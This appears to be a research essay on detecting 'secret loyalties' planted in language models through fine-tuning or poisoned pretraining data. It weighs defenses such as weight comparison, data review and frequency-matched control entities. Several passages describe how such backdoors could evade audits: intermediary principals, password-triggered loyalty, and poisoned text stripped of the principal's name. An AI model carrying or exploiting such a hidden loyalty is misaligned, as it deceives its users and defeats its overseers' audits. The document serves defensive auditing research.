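The attacker may also be different from the entity the model favors. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count states and insiders among the main actors who might tamper with a model. A state could make a model favor a contractor it secretly controls, and an engineer could make it favor a relative's company. There are far too many possible intermediaries for an auditor to list. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that attackers can study auditors' methods and adapt to them, so an attacker who knew the list could choose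 a name that isn't on it.

Using an intermediary limits what the attacker gains. A model that favors a contractor would help the state only in matters that involve the contractor, such as purchasing decisions. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that help a small group seize power, and for those the model would probably need to know whose power to increase. His argument is therefore stronger for broad loyalties than for narrow commercial ones.

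The principal can also be a role, such as the US president. A search for the current president's name might miss a loyalty to the office, especially if they took office after the model's pretraining data ended. An auditor can add major offices to the list, which the model will represent well. Adding minor ones, such as the head of purchasing at a ministry, would make the list much longer.

A loyal model may also need a way to recognize its principal, perhaps by a password or information only the principal would have. In the extreme case, the model would serve anyone who supplied the password, and its weights would not need to contain the principal's name. A search by name could not find that loyalty, even if the principal were a head of state. Auditors could instead try to impersonate the principal, but they would need to guess what the model accepts as proof.

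### Defenses that need no name

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering can compare it with the current model without naming a suspect. Such comparisons can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning, though mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the trace. An earlier copy is easier to obtain than the matched control in *LoyalLens*, but all the training since then will also have changed the model. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining text, the earlier copy may already have the loyalty.

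The auditor can also combine the earlier copy with a list of names. For each candidate e, the auditor would calculate

change(e) = [score after(e) − score before(e)] − average change in the controls' scores

Each name then serves as its own baseline. In the invented example above, the obscure company with the strong signal rises from 2 to 6. That change of 4 would stand out even though 6 is below the threshold for famous companies. Ordinary training may still affect rare and common names differently, so the auditor would need controls of similar rarity here too.

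Reviewing the training data is another defense that doesn't require developers to suspect a particular principal. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters that detect poisoned content and records of what data the developer used and where it came from. The attack could be easier to spot in the data if the principal is little known. If pretraining text mentions a company ten times and the fine-tuning data mentions it 3,000 times, a simple count would reveal the increase, whereas an extra 3,000 mentions of Russia would stand out less.

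A reviewer could still miss a small amount of poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If those documents were scattered among a billion others, a reviewer who checked a random million would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. Kwon expects a broad loyalty to need more data than a simple backdoor, but how much more is unknown.

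The poisoned text might not mention the principal at all. Kwon describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers prompted a model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed all overt references to the country and trained a different model on the rest. That model also came to favor the United Kingdom. Screening the data with a language model given an exact description of the attack did not prevent the transfer.

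However, the second model already knew about the United Kingdom. Such data seems less likely to make a model favor a company it had never read about, since the text would not contain the company's name. If so, an attacker with a very obscure principal would have to use text that names it, which a data review would be more likely to catch. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Data review also depends on access to the training data. Kwon thinks most leading AI companies are closer to relying on audits of the finished model than to being able to inspect everything that went into it.

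### Controls as rare as the suspect

A search within a single model depends on its controls, because ordinary models already favor some entities. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, measured this by swapping names in sentences whose wording already determined the right label. One sentence described an ambitious policy plan whose funding claims collapsed when partners checked them, so the right label was "not credible" whichever country the sentence named. They then compared each entity with all the others:

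δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ_t) / σ_t

Here s(e, t) is how favorably the model labels entity e in sentence t, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of that score over all entities.

Elbouanani and colleagues studied ordinary bias, not planted loyalties, and found that across 16 models, left-wing politicians and Western companies were favored, while defense and pharmaceutical companies scored lower. A Western software company could score above average in a model with no loyalty to it, while a loyalty to an arms manufacturer might only raise its score to normal. An auditor should compare each company with others from the same industry and region.

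Fame is another difference to control for. Elbouanani and colleagues chose politicians who often appeared in news articles, which suits their purpose. But if an auditor compared a village mayor with those politicians, an unusual score might reflect the mayor's obscurity.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) give a useful example of calibration in *PowerBench*. They asked 24 models to help users gain power or take it from others, then swapped the nationalities of the user and the affected party. When they swapped the US and China, the models' refusals moved in one direction more consistently than chance would explain, by 0.14 on a scale where 1 means that every changed response moved the same way. For two neutral countries, the figure was −0.004, as expected if the models had no bias between them.

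The models were also more willing to help others take power from the US than to help US users take power from others. A planted loyalty to the US could partly cancel this bias and make the model look neutral. The neutral countries show how much variation to expect without a bias, but an auditor would also need to know how ordinary models treat the US.

Removing an entity's associations doesn't produce a perfectly neutral control either. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), the models judged sentiment more consistently for a control group without political attributes, but some bias remained. Invented names may have the same problem, since a name's spelling can suggest a country or a social group.

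To build frequency-matched controls for a company with 50 mentions in the pretraining text, an auditor could choose several hundred others with between 25 and 100. The controls should come from the same industry and country, have names that split into a similar number of tokens, and share no name with anything famous. The auditor would run the same scenarios for all of them and calculate

z(e) = (score(e) − μ_c) / σ_c

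where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the matched controls' scores. With only 200 controls, a threshold that 1% exceed would depend on the two or three highest scores, so more would be better.

The long tail contains many candidates for such controls. In Gottesman and colleagues' annotated Wikipedia text, 99.7% of entities fall outside the most frequently linked group. Suitable controls are harder to find for the most famous principals, because few countries appear in text as often as the US or China.

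The counts must be accurate, however. For the rarest entities, Gottesman and colleagues' index found only a few more correct passages than a string search did. But these entities have so few passages in total that even a difference that small could match a company with the wrong controls.

Matching control names to the candidate by pretraining mentions is not enough if the candidate also appeared often in later training. For example, one of the developer's large customers might appear in thousands of innocent fine-tuning examples. The best controls would have appeared about as often in later training, but in neutral content, as in *LoyalLens*. An auditor without access to the training data can match names only on substitutes such as the number of page views or Wikidata statements, and which entities count as rare often depends on the substitute used.
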